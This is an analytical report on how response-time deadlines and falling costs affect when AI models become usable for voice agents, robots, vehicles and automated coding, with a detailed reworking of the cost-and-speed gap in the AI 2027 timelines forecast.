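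A forecaster can roughly estimate the yearly rise in speed from the price evidence. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a fall in cost of about threefold a year to better algorithms. Speed would also rise threefold if that fall came entirely from using fewer tokens, but only 1.7-fold, by Erdil's square-root rule, if it came entirely from smaller models. With another 10% a year from better chips, speed at fixed performance would rise between 1.9-fold and 3.3-fold a year. This is a guess built on two approximations, so a forecast should use a wider range, perhaps 1.3-fold to 5-fold.

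Where providers sell a faster tier, forecasters can use the rate at which prices fall as well as the rate at which speed rises. Suppose an AI at standard speed is just cheap enough for a use but writes six times too slowly. If speed rises between 1.9-fold and 3.3-fold a year, the AI will be fast enough in 18 to 33 months. But if buyers can already get six times the speed for six times the price, the AI becomes usable once the faster tier's price has fallen sixfold. That takes about 13 months if prices fall fivefold a year and 9 months if they fall tenfold. This works only up to the highest speed that providers can reliably supply, and only for the time the model spends writing.

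## Tasks with fixed deadlines: speech, robots and vehicles

Some tasks have a *fixed deadline*, after which an answer is useless. A driving system that takes three seconds to recognise a child in the road has failed, even if its answer is accurate. Writing software is usually different, because an engineer who waits an hour for a program can still use it.

Spending more often can't make a model meet a fixed deadline, because beyond some point adding chips no longer makes it faster. The best model may therefore be too slow to use at any price. Practical use then has to wait until a smaller or faster model is good enough, and cutting the price of the best model does not shorten that wait.

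### Conversation

In conversation, the most common gap between one speaker and the next is about 200 milliseconds across languages, including sign languages, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*. Retrieving a word and preparing to say it takes at least 600 milliseconds, so people must start planning a reply while the other person is still talking. *Human turn-taking development* cites a study of 24 languages that found an average gap of 59 milliseconds.

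Early voice systems waited until the user seemed to have finished, then transcribed the speech, wrote a reply and read it aloud. Newer *full-duplex* models listen and speak at the same time. Google launched one of the fastest, Gemini 4 Live, on 2 December 2026, with response times less than a third of its predecessor's (McNeal, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*).

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists how long each model takes to make its first sound and how well it answers spoken reasoning questions. The table shows the best score available within each time limit in December 2026.

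| Longest wait allowed | Best model within the limit | Its wait | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | Raon SpeechChat | 0.04 seconds | 57.5% |
| 0.5 seconds | Gemini 4 Live | 0.39 seconds | 98.3% |
| 1 second | Phonic 1.1 | 0.80 seconds | 99.5% |
| 2 seconds | Ming-3.0-audio-flash | 1.12 seconds | 99.8% |

The deadline barely lowers scores on this test if users will accept a half-second wait, but it lowers them by about 40 points if users insist on the 0.2-second gap typical of human conversation. These questions are easy for current models, though, and losses on harder tests have been much larger.

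*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 voice systems and several text models on 2,931 questions from five text benchmarks, adapted to be asked aloud. OpenAI's GPT-realtime, the best model that handled speech directly, averaged 11.3%, while GPT-5 averaged 54.0% in text. On contest mathematics, GPT-realtime scored 6.1% and GPT-5 scored 74.8% at a low effort setting. No voice system that responded within 1.5 seconds scored above 11%.

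GPT-5 would have missed that deadline too. It took about 36 seconds to start answering at the setting that scored 54.0%, and 4.5 seconds at the low setting, which scored 51.7%. GPT-4o, an older text model that started answering in about a second, scored only 16.5%. Most of the gap between voice and text may therefore come from the lack of time to reason rather than from speech itself.

Lin and colleagues doubted that more time would help. When they let Audio Flamingo 3, an open voice model, think before it spoke, its delay before answering rose from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds and its score fell from 1.7% to 1.5%. They also built a system in which GPT-5 did the reasoning and a faster model spoke the answer, which scored 59.1% on the mathematics, well below GPT-5 in text. They concluded that voice systems probably need a different architecture. But Audio Flamingo 3 could answer hardly any of the questions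 even without thinking first, so its result is weak evidence of how much thinking would help stronger models.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence. It compared voice and text agents on the same 278 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. An agent succeeded only if it left the company's database in the correct state and gave the customer the right information. The voice agents took about a second to react.

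| Agent and conditions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 in text, reasoning before it answers | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 in text, answering without that reasoning | 54% |
| Best voice agent, clear speech | 51% |
| Best voice agent, with noise, accents and interruptions | 38% |

The largest drop, 31 points, is between the text model that reasons before answering and the one that does not. Moving from text to clear speech lowers the score by only another 3 points. The models differ in more than their thinking time, so this breakdown is rough, but it suggests that the deadline caused most of the drop.

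The last 13 points were lost to reliability problems that a faster model would not necessarily fix. Agents often failed to record names and email addresses correctly even when callers spelled them out, so they could not confirm who was calling. Accents alone lowered the score of xAI's agent on the retail tasks by 18 points, and the score of Google's by only 1.

Voice agents improved quickly once they could reason. Sierra, the company that built the test, reports in *𝜏-voice* that the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. An xAI voice model that reasons added 29 of those 37 points in about two months. Lin and colleagues now look too pessimistic about extra thinking.

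### How many months voice trails text

GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and by Sierra's figures an xAI voice model passed its score of 54% in April 2026. That is a lag of 12 months, or more if an earlier text model had already reached 54%. It is slightly uncertain whether the voice model passed GPT-4.1, because *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* cites a score of 52.1% for it in tests by Artificial Analysis.

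GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 85%. Sixteen months later, the best voice model listed by Artificial Analysis, Phonic 1.1, had reached 82.8%, apparently on the same version of the test. Voice models had therefore almost matched GPT-5's score after 16 months, though differences between the two testers' methods could change that lag by several months.

Developers' own descriptions suggest a shorter lag. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (May 2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2 nine months after GPT-5 as the company's first voice model with "GPT‑5‑class reasoning". But GPT-Realtime-2 completed only 39.8% of the customer-service tasks in Artificial Analysis' tests, so nine months understates the lag for this kind of work.

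For customer service by phone, a forecaster could therefore add 12 to 16 months to the date when a text model first does the task. The lag may be longer for harder reasoning. On Lin and colleagues' questions, GPT-realtime, released in August 2025, scored lower than GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released 15 months earlier. Text models' scores on the customer-service test have also levelled off at around 85%, so a voice model that matches them may still be far behind on harder tasks.

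A system can also divide the work so that only part of it has to meet the deadline. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes this approach in OpenAI's GPT-Live, where a fast voice model keeps the conversation going and hands difficult questions to a slower, more capable model. OpenAI loads the conversation into the slower model in advance, so that it can start work as soon as the voice model hands over a question.

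In Artificial Analysis' tests, GPT-Live-1 completed 59.3% of the customer-service tasks when backed by OpenAI's Sol model at low effort, and 74.5% when backed by Astra at medium effort. The wait for the first sound rose only from 1.24 to 1.34 seconds. But that sound may just be "let me check", and the caller will not wait indefinitely for the answer. A forecast for such a system needs one time limit for the first response and a longer one for the useful answer.

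### Robots

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. One pass through such a model takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), but the motors in a robot's joints need a new target at least 50 times a second, or every 20 milliseconds. A model that produced one target per pass would be 2.5 to 15 times too slow. *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026) reports that the controllers of industrial robots need at least 500 inputs a second, while most of these models produce 3 to 10.

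A robot can stop and wait for each calculation. *FutureRTC* (2026) describes the resulting movement as accurate but stop-and-go. That may be acceptable for stacking boxes, but a robot trying to catch a falling cup has no time to pause.

The usual remedy is *action chunking*, in which the model predicts a series of actions in one pass. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) applies this to a robot that steers a medical camera inside the body. Its model takes 70.1 milliseconds to predict 20 actions, which is 3.5 milliseconds per action, or about 285 actions a second, if the robot uses all 20. An earlier model, EndoVLA, took 676 milliseconds to produce a single action.

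Chunking raises the number of actions per second but not the number of new images the robot can process. The newer endoscopy model can still process only about 14 images a second. A robot therefore has two deadlines, one for sending the next command to its motors and another for reacting to a change in its surroundings.

A robot can take much longer to respond to a change than its model takes to compute a plan. The model in *Any2Act* (2026) takes 180 milliseconds to plan two seconds of movement, plus about 20 milliseconds to track its progress. The robot carries out the first second of the plan, which contains 30 actions, and then switches to a new one. If an object moves just after the model receives an observation, the robot may take about 1.2 seconds to respond, because the next observation can be up to a second away and the new plan takes another 0.2 seconds. Until then, the motors follow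 the old plan, even if it no longer suits the situation.

Each new plan also starts from an image that is slightly out of date, so the robot may jerk when it switches plans. *Real-time chunking* reduces this problem by fixing the actions that the robot will carry out while it computes the new plan, and planning the rest to follow smoothly from them. The original method adds computation, which lengthens the delay. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, 2025) avoids this extra computation by simulating delays during training. With the new method, the company's π0.6 model built boxes and made espresso as well and as quickly as with the original. In simulation, the new method did better when delays were long.

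Another remedy is to combine a slow planner with a fast controller. *Leap-VLA* (2026) runs its large vision-language model at a low rate and a small "action expert" at a high rate. The large model can then be slower than the motors require, but the small one must handle anything that happens between the large model's updates without it. A forecast for such a robot depends on the quality of both models.

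A published latency applies only to the hardware it was measured on. *Any2Act* measured its 180-millisecond latency on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. A robot could send its images to such a chip over a network, but this adds delay, and the robot would lose its planner whenever the connection failed. Running the model on the robot avoids both problems but usually means using a weaker chip, and the chip must run on the robot's battery.

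The reaction time a job requires is also uncertain. According to *VLALagBench* (2026), existing benchmarks give limited insight into how delay affects a robot's success. Forecasters can measure the required reaction time for a particular job by lengthening an artificial delay in a working system until its success rate falls below the required level. The longest delay the system can tolerate is the deadline.

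### Vehicles

A car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour covers 3 metres every tenth of a second. At that speed, the response times in *CritiqueDriveVLM* (2026), a study of driving models that reason, correspond to these distances:

| Model | Response time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| AgentThink, which reasons and calls software tools | 5.4 seconds | 162 metres |
| The study's own model, writing out its reasoning | 3.5 seconds | 104 metres |
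| A version trained to answer without writing it out | 0.42 seconds | 12 metres |

The first two are too slow to control a car in traffic, however good their reasoning is. The researchers distilled the third from the second.

A car's computer has to work within tight limits on power and memory, and it can't rely on a data centre because the connection may drop. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that several high-resolution cameras at a high frame rate produce very long inputs for the computer to process, and concludes that real-time limits remain difficult to meet.

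*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a vehicle also needs bounded latency, meaning that even the slowest response must arrive in time. Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second and one in a thousand takes two seconds. The car would go two seconds without a new decision about once every 100 seconds of driving, even though its average response would still be fast.

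*Outcome-Guided Distillation* (2026) compares the speed of large and small driving models on the same two Nvidia A6000 graphics cards. A model with 78 billion parameters took 455 milliseconds per token, while a distilled model with 8 billion took 68. At those speeds, a 20-token sentence would take about 9 seconds with the large model and 1.4 seconds with the small one. Even the smaller model is too slow to explain a hazard before braking, so the system uses a separate part with 1 billion parameters to plot the car's path. This part takes 76.5 milliseconds and plots the path without writing it out token by token.

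The smaller language model was 6.7 times as fast, although Erdil's square-root rule would predict about 3.1 times. The rule only holds if a provider can spread a larger model over more chips. Forecasters should not apply it to on-board computers such as a car's, because the set of chips is fixed and the time per token rises almost in proportion to the model's size.

Smaller driving models are not always worse. *Orion-Lite* (2026) replaced a 7-billion-parameter language model with a much smaller network, which consistently drove better than the original in a simulator where its decisions affected what happened next. It probably helped that the small model learned from recorded routes as well as from the larger model. *RT-VLA* (2026) also uses a small distilled model to drive, and produces explanations in words only afterwards, when needed. Both results suggest that a model built for one task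 can do without much of what makes a general model large and slow.

### Forecasting when a model will meet the deadline

The forecaster starts by estimating the largest model that can meet the deadline on the available hardware. If reading the model's parameters from memory takes most of the time, a rough formula is:

largest model in bytes = time left for calculation × bytes read per second / number of passes

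Suppose a robot must react within 250 milliseconds, and its cameras and motors use 50 of them. That leaves 200 milliseconds for the model, which must run ten passes in sequence. If the on-board computer reads 300 billion bytes a second, it can read at most 0.2 × 300 billion / 10, or 6 billion bytes, per pass. At one byte per parameter, the largest usable model has 6 billion parameters. The true limit is lower, because this calculation leaves out the arithmetic needed to process the camera images.

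The forecaster then estimates when a model of that size will be good enough. Epoch AI found that models able to run on one high-end gaming graphics card match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Such a card can hold models of up to about 40 billion parameters. The lag has been longer for phones. The investor Tunguz reports that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which has about 4 billion effective parameters and runs on a phone, matched GPT-4o's performance 23 months after GPT-4o was released. This comparison uses a single programming benchmark, so it is weak evidence.

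Together, these figures suggest that models with 40 billion parameters trail the best models by about 9 months and models with 4 billion by about 23 months, so making a model ten times smaller adds about 14 months to the lag. By that estimate, a model with 6 billion parameters trails by about 20 months. If the first demonstration comes in January 2027, the robot could have a suitable model in about September 2028.

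On the same estimate, doubling the computer's memory speed would double the limit on model size and bring the date forward by about four months. Halving the time left for calculation would delay it by the same amount. The forecast therefore depends more on how quickly small models improve than on the exact deadline or chip.

A range of 12 to 30 months would reflect the uncertainty better than a single figure of 20. The lag could be longer because, as Epoch AI warns, benchmarks may overstate how well small models do in real use. It could be shorter for a narrow task on which distillation works as well as it did in *Orion-Lite*. Physical tasks may also follow a different trend, since both lags come from tests of language models.

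### Separating latency from reliability and regulation

A model can meet the deadline and still make too many mistakes. To tell whether latency is the obstacle, testers can pause a simulator while the model computes its next action. If the model drives safely with these pauses but crashes in real time, it needs to be faster. If it crashes in both cases, faster chips won't help, and the forecaster needs a separate estimate of how quickly the model's errors will decline.

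That estimate can easily account for most of the forecast delay. Suppose a driving model makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 kilometres, and the planned use allows one every million. The error rate has to fall 100-fold. If it halves every six months, that takes about 3.3 years, even if the model already responds in time.

Regulation may add to the delay, because testing for approval often can't start until the developer has a finished system. If a suitable on-board model for a car appeared in September 2028, 20 months after the first demonstration, and safety testing and approval took another 18 months, the car could enter service in March 2030. Only the first 20 months of that 38-month delay would be due to the deadline. A forecast for a warehouse robot with the same computer and deadline, but no need for approval, should include only those 20 months.

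## Computing the delay: the AI 2027 forecast worked through

The timing study behind AI 2027 is the clearest published forecast that adds a separate delay for cost and speed. In April 2025, Lifland, Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch each estimated a *cost-and-speed gap*, the number of months it would take to get from an AI that does an AI company's coding at human cost and speed to a superhuman coder, which does it far faster and more cheaply. Their median estimates were 6.9, 6 and 13.5 months, respectively.

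All three explained their reasoning, which made the method easy to inspect and exposed a mistake. According to a correction added to the study in December 2025, Lifland's estimate of 6.9 months should have been about 9 or 22 months, depending on the data.

### How the forecast adds up the gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods, and Lifland gave more weight to the one called *benchmarks and gaps*. It starts from the date when an AI scores 1.5 on RE-Bench, which they took to be roughly the best human's average score with eight hours per task. Such an AI would still be far from replacing a company's engineers, because RE-Bench tasks are short, need little background knowledge and come with an automatic scorer.

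The forecasters therefore listed seven gaps between that AI and a superhuman coder, each ending at a milestone strictly harder than the last. The AI must first complete month-long projects 80% of the time at human cost and speed. Next it must do so in codebases of more than 500,000 lines, then without ready-made tests or detailed instructions, and so on. The table gives the median estimate for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

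| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer projects | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

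The cost and speed gap makes up 16% to 18% of the sum of the gaps in each forecast. For Lifland and Jurkovic, it is the second-largest gap, or close to it, after longer projects. FutureSearch expected missing feedback and unforeseen problems to cause more delay than cost and speed.

The sums in the last row are only a rough guide to the total, because medians do not simply add. For example, if two gaps are each equally likely to take 2, 6 or 18 months, each has a median of 6 months, and the medians sum to 12. But if the gaps vary independently, the median of the nine equally likely totals is 20 months, because a long gap adds more months than a short one saves.

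Lifland's 80% range for the cost and speed gap runs from 1 to 48 months, Jurkovic's from 1 to 36 and FutureSearch's from 4.5 to 36. Lifland and Jurkovic used a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, so the median alone understates the expected delay. With Lifland's figures, the median is 6.9 months but the average is about 22, and the gap has about a one in five chance of lasting more than two years.

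### Where the three estimates came from

Lifland started from Epoch AI's 2025 price study, which found a median price fall of 50-fold a year. He expected the cost of agents' work to fall faster, partly because the study left out savings from using fewer tokens. The study's price trends also started below human cost, and Lifland thought costs fall fastest while they are still very high, just after a task first becomes possible.

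RE-Bench seemed to support a faster rate. Between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cost of a given score fell about tenfold in four months, or 1,000-fold a year. Newer data suggested that this jump was unusually large, so Lifland discounted it. He settled on a rate between 10-fold and 10,000-fold a year, at which a 30-fold fall would take between four months and a year and a half. He then widened that range to between one month and four years. The median of 6.9 months is the geometric mean of those limits.

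Jurkovic relied on a few price comparisons. GPT-4o mini came out about a year and a half after GPT-4, with similar benchmark scores, and cost $0.60 per million output tokens instead of $60. Jurkovic counted this as a price drop of roughly tenfold a year, though a 100-fold drop in 18 months is closer to 22-fold a year. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet half a year later at about a third of the cost, allowing for R1's greater use of tokens, which does come to about tenfold a year.

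Jurkovic's best guess was that the first systems able to do the work would have to become 10 to 100 times cheaper before they cost less per hour than an engineer. If costs fall tenfold a year, that takes one to two years, much longer than the 6-month median. Jurkovic also gave two reasons to expect a shorter delay. OpenAI's o3-mini had matched an earlier result on the ARC-AGI puzzles at a hundredth of the cost, and companies might never let running costs rise far above human wages, in which case the first capable system would be cheap from the start.

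FutureSearch calculated the delay for several cases. If speed improves along with cost, cost only has to fall 30-fold, which takes about 10.5 months at 50-fold a year. If cost and speed each have to improve 30-fold separately, the total is 900-fold, which takes about three years at tenfold a year. FutureSearch thought this case too conservative. Its middle case was an AI that starts near human cost but already works five times as fast as a person. That AI still has to become six times faster and 30 times cheaper, a 180-fold improvement in all.

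FutureSearch estimated that a 180-fold fall would take 29 months, assuming a tenfold fall each year. The basic formula gives log 180 / log 10 = 2.26 years, or about 27 months. The error doesn't matter because the final median, 13.5 months, is about half of either figure.

Schwarz, one of the FutureSearch forecasters, attributes FutureSearch's longer estimate to slower expected rates. The forecasters expected token costs to fall about tenfold a year, not 50-fold, and doubted that the number of tokens needed would keep falling 1,000-fold a year. Later price studies support their estimate for token costs. But at tenfold a year, even the 30-fold fall takes 18 months, so FutureSearch's median is shorter than its own rate implies. The median combines the views of two forecasters, and one of them may have given more weight to the 50-fold trend.

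FutureSearch expected superhuman coders much later than the other two forecasters did, but cost and speed account for only 7 of the about 39 months of extra delay that Schwarz lists. The largest share, 14 months, comes from work without outside feedback. Schwarz argues that if a project takes a person six months, developers may need about that long to produce training examples or check the AI's results.

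### Thirty times the agents at thirty times the speed

Lifland mistakenly treated a 30-fold fall in the cost of a task as enough to meet both the cost and speed requirements for a superhuman coder. The cost of a task is the agent's running cost per second multiplied by the seconds it takes. If the cost per second stays the same, a task that becomes 30 times cheaper must also be finished 30 times sooner, so Lifland concluded that the speed requirement would be met as well.

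But the definition requires 30 times as many agents as engineers, as well as the 30-fold speed. Suppose a company with 1,000 engineers can afford 1,000 agents working at human speed. If the agents learn to do each task with a thirtieth of the tokens, they work 30 times as fast. Each agent still costs the same per hour, however, so the company can still afford only 1,000 of the 30,000 it needs.

The correction counts copies and speed separately and then combines them into a single quantity, *parallel labour*, measured in agents working at the original speed:

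parallel labour = number of copies × speed²

The required rise is 30 × 30², or 27,000-fold. The delay depends on how fast parallel labour grows, which the correction calculates from two sets of data.

On RE-Bench, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost the same per token as the older one and wrote at about the same speed, 58 tokens per second against 66. The tenfold saving therefore came from using fewer tokens, which also made the agent ten times as fast. Together, the saving and the speedup raised parallel labour 100-fold (10 × 10) in four months, which is a million-fold a year. At that rate, a 27,000-fold increase takes log 27,000 / log 1,000,000 = 0.74 years, so the delay is about 9 months.

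In the Epoch AI data, a 30-fold fall in token prices accompanied a doubling of speed, and the correction assumes that both changes take nine months. The company can then buy 30 times as many tokens, but each agent uses them twice as fast, so it can run only 15 times as many agents. Parallel labour therefore rises by 15 × 2², or 60-fold, in nine months, which gives a delay of 1.87 years, or about 22 months.

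Both results are within Lifland's original range of 1 to 48 months, and the study's table still shows the old median. But under the corrected formula, a gap of 6.9 months would require parallel labour to grow about 50 million-fold a year, far faster than even the RE-Bench trend, which Lifland considered unusually fast.

### What the squared speed assumes

Squaring the speed assumes that one agent working twice as fast is worth four agents working at the original speed. This is reasonable when much of the work has to happen in order. If all the tasks are independent, the faster agent is worth only two, and the exponent should be 1. But if even a tenth of a project has to happen in order, then by Amdahl's law no number of copies at the original speed can match an agent that is 30 times as fast.

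No single exponent can therefore fit all of a company's coding. A recalculation with other exponents, which does not appear in the study, shows how much the choice matters:

| Exponent on speed | Required rise in parallel labour | Delay on RE-Bench data | Delay on Epoch AI data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900-fold | 12 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 27,000-fold | 9 months | 22 months |
| 3 | 810,000-fold | 8 months | 26 months |

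A higher exponent raises the requirement but also makes each gain in speed count for more, so the two effects partly cancel. The choice of data matters more than the exponent.

A more serious weakness is that many copies can meet the target even if each is too slow. On the Epoch AI data, after 22 months the company could run about 850 times as many agents, but each would be only 5.6 times as fast. That meets the 27,000-fold target but not the definition, which requires a 30-fold speed. To reach that speed, the company would have to run fewer agents on faster service.

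Today's prices suggest that it could. An agent on GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast tier uses up to eight times as many tokens per hour at six times the price per token, so it costs up to 48 times as much per hour. The squared rule would give 64 times. Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 is 2.5 times as fast and costs 5 times as much per hour, while the rule would give 6.25 times. Extra speed currently costs slightly less than the correction assumes, at least up to the highest speed on sale.

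The RE-Bench version requires the opposite trade, giving up speed to run more agents. After 9 months, the agents would be about 160 times as fast, but there would be no more of them. Slowing each agent down 5.5-fold would have to free enough computing power to run 30 agents. That looks harder, because discounts for slow service are modest, at most 40% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why the other method adds only four months

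Lifland and Jurkovic's second method, *time horizon extension*, is simpler. It extends METR's trend from the 15-minute tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do 80% of the time in early 2025 to the length of task a superhuman coder would need to handle. Lifland's median estimate of that length was 10 years of human work, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. The method then adds 4 months for cost and speed, with an 80% range from half a month to 30 months, and subtracts about a month because companies have better models than they have released.

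Lifland and Jurkovic cut the 6.9 months by about half because METR's agents were already 5 to 10 times cheaper than people on average, and roughly 5 times as fast.

The same correction should apply here. An agent that finishes tasks five times as fast as a person, at a fifth to a tenth of the cost per task, costs 50% to 100% as much per hour. The budget for one person therefore buys one or two agents, each worth 25 (5²) agents at human speed. That leaves a 540-fold to 1,080-fold rise still to come, which takes about 6 months on the RE-Bench data and about 14 or 15 on the Epoch AI data. The study did not publish this calculation, but by its corrected method the 4-month estimate should be longer.

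The agents' head start may also be smaller than it looks. METR compared them with skilled people who were new to the code, but a superhuman coder must beat the company's best engineer. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to solve problems from its own codebase. An agent five times as fast as the contractors would at best match the maintainers. Lifland expected this difference to shrink on longer projects, since newcomers have time to learn the code.

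Both methods also simplify by treating human cost as the point at which 5% of the company's compute can run one human-speed agent per engineer. If that share could run two, the required rise would be half as large. On the Epoch AI data, this would shorten the delay by only about a month and a half, so the assumption matters much less than the rate.

### The delay at the price declines measured since

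The following table is a new calculation, not part of the published forecast. It shows how long the cost part takes at the 50-fold rate from Epoch AI's 2025 study, at the tenfold rate FutureSearch preferred, and at the 4.6-fold open-weight rate, which is the appropriate rate for a company that runs its own model.

| Fall in cost needed | 50x a year | 10x a year | 4.6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-fold (speed improves along with cost) | 10 months | 18 months | 27 months |
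| 180-fold (the AI starts five times as fast as a person) | 16 months | 27 months | 41 months |
| 900-fold (30 times the agents, each 30 times as fast) | 21 months | 35 months | 53 months |

Every computed delay is longer than Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians, and only the delay for a 30-fold fall at the old rate is shorter than FutureSearch's. At the rates measured since, meeting even the easiest requirement takes at least a year and a half.

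The corrected formula can also use the newer rates. If the cost of a task falls by some factor and speed rises by another, an agent does more tasks per hour, but each task costs less. The number of agents the company can afford changes by the fall in cost divided by the rise in speed. Multiplying by speed squared then gives a simple result:

delay in years = log 27,000 / log(yearly fall in cost per task × yearly rise in speed)

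If cost falls 4.6-fold to tenfold a year, and speed at fixed performance rises 1.9-fold to 3.3-fold, the rough range derived earlier from Erdil's rules, then parallel labour grows about 9-fold to 33-fold a year. The delay is then 35 to 56 months, or 22 to 39 months if the calculation starts from METR's cheaper and faster agents.

These delays are probably too long, because the rates come mainly from tests with short questions. Agents can waste a lot of effort on long projects, so better models may save far more tokens there, as the RE-Bench comparison suggests. The cost of a newly reached ability also seems to fall fastest in the first year. Still, anyone who expects a gap of six months would have to justify assuming either that agents' costs and speeds will improve much faster than any broad price study has found, or that the first capable system will start well below human cost.

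### One gap after another, or several at once

Adding the gaps together assumes that the AI crosses them one after another. This is true by definition, because each milestone includes the ones before it. For example, an AI can't do all of a company's coding cheaply before it can do all of it at human cost.

However, developers start cutting costs before the last capability arrives. While some teams teach an AI to handle large codebases, others design cheaper models and faster chips. Schwarz notes that the gaps can be crossed in sequence or in parallel. If the capability work took three years and general improvements cut costs threefold each year, the finished AI could be 27 times cheaper than if it had arrived at the start, and most of the cost gap might already be closed.

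Whether that happens depends on what developers do with the savings. If they spend them on running larger models that reason for longer, each new ability still arrives near human cost and the full gap remains. Frontier prices have risen this way on some benchmarks, but the reply to Ord found no such rise for software agents, which remained far cheaper than people. The forecast therefore probably adds too many months for software by starting the last stage at human cost.

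The gaps may also be long or short together. Lifland and Jurkovic gave them a correlation of 0.7 in the simulation because if one capability proves hard to reach, the others probably will too. In the earlier example of two gaps of 2, 6 or 18 months, a perfect correlation would leave only three possible totals: 4, 12 and 36 months. The median would fall from 20 months to 12, but the chance of a 36-month total would rise from one in nine to one in three. Correlation therefore makes the median date earlier and very late dates more likely.

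A positive correlation is less obviously right for cost than for the other gaps, such as large codebases and connected projects, so a forecaster could reasonably use a lower one. Slow research would delay both new abilities and cheaper versions of them, but if the abilities take a decade to arrive, chips will have had a decade to get cheaper.

### How AI research help shortens the gap

The 6.9 months are months of progress at the 2024 pace. The forecasters expected AI to speed up its own development, so the same progress would take less calendar time. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast. The simulation starts from a small speedup and approaches that figure as the AI crosses the gaps. Cost and speed come near the end of the list, so most of the speedup applies to them.

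A bug made this effect too strong. titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, showed that the model implied implausible speedups when run backwards. Lifland and colleagues replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025) that they had meant a speedup rising from 1.1 to 8.5 to be 1.87 halfway through, but the code gave 3.06. Fixing the bug moved the time horizon method's median date for a superhuman coder about 9 months later.

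The bug shortens the cost-and-speed gap alone by less than a month. Three quarters of the way through, the intended formula gives an algorithmic speedup of about 3.5, and the faulty one about 5.1. The model treats algorithms as half of all progress and assumes that the other half, computing power, keeps its old pace. Overall progress is then about 2.3 times as fast as in 2024, or 3.1 times with the bug. Lifland's 6.9 months of progress would therefore take about 3 calendar months, instead of 2.3 with the bug.

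A delay of two years shrinks in the same proportion, to less than 11 months, so the assumed speedup matters as much as the rate at which costs fall. But the speedup may not apply in full. Part of the fall in cost comes from better chips, and a coding AI does little to speed up a chip factory. FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) argues that real experiments take weeks or months, which limits how far faster coding can accelerate research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to this forecast, put full coding automation about three to five years later, largely because it assumed smaller speedups before that point.

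titotal also objected that the model had too many parts for the few data points behind it, and that one gap contradicted the rest. Lifland had based the estimate for large codebases on a doubling time of about three months for time horizons. In the runs where horizon growth keeps accelerating, they would be doubling faster than that by then. Lifland and colleagues conceded that this might be true, and no longer estimate each gap separately. On complexity, they replied that they would have had to adjust for the missing factors by intuition anyway, and that a number in the model is easier for others to examine.

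The history of the cost-and-speed estimate supports both critics and defenders of elaborate models. The estimate rested on a handful of price comparisons and a conceptual mistake, as critics might expect. But the mistake could be found and corrected only because Lifland had written down the steps. An unexplained allowance of "six months or so" would have been just as wrong and much harder to improve.

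The gap begins only when an AI can do all of a company's coding at human cost and speed, so its length cannot yet be checked, but other parts of the forecast can. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that progress was roughly 70% to 90% as fast as in AI 2027. Lifland now thinks that his overall median of 2030, which allowed for factors outside the model, looks better than the model's December 2028. FutureSearch, Schwarz's company, moved its forecast from 2032 to 2031 in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). These changes were based on new abilities and political events, so they are not evidence that either six months or two years is the right allowance for cost.

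### Counting the cost limit twice

A forecaster who borrows this method needs to know whether the starting trend already includes a limit on cost. Lifland and Jurkovic's trend does, because they count a task towards the time horizon only if the AI does it at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. METR sets no such rule, but in early 2025 the agents it tested cost so much less than people that adding the rule would not have changed the results.

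Lifland repeated the condition in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. According to the response to titotal, the condition in the successor model is that the AI must be as fast as the company's median engineer for that kind of work, and its share of the compute set aside for automation must be no larger than the share of engineers who would otherwise do the task. If 2% of the engineers work on something, the AI may use up to 2% of that compute.

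Suppose that an AI first completes month-long projects in January 2028, at ten times the human cost, and that costs fall tenfold a year. A trend without a cost limit gives January 2028 as the date, and a trend limited to human cost gives January 2029. If the intended use requires a tenth of the human cost, the correct date is January 2030, two years after the first date and one year after the second. Adding two years to the second date would count the fall to human cost twice and wrongly give January 2031.

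Jurkovic's reasoning comes close to this error. The gap should begin once systems match human cost, but Jurkovic's argument includes the 10-fold to 100-fold fall in cost that the first systems would need to become cheaper than an engineer. In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, that wait belongs to the earlier milestones, which all require systems to work at human cost.

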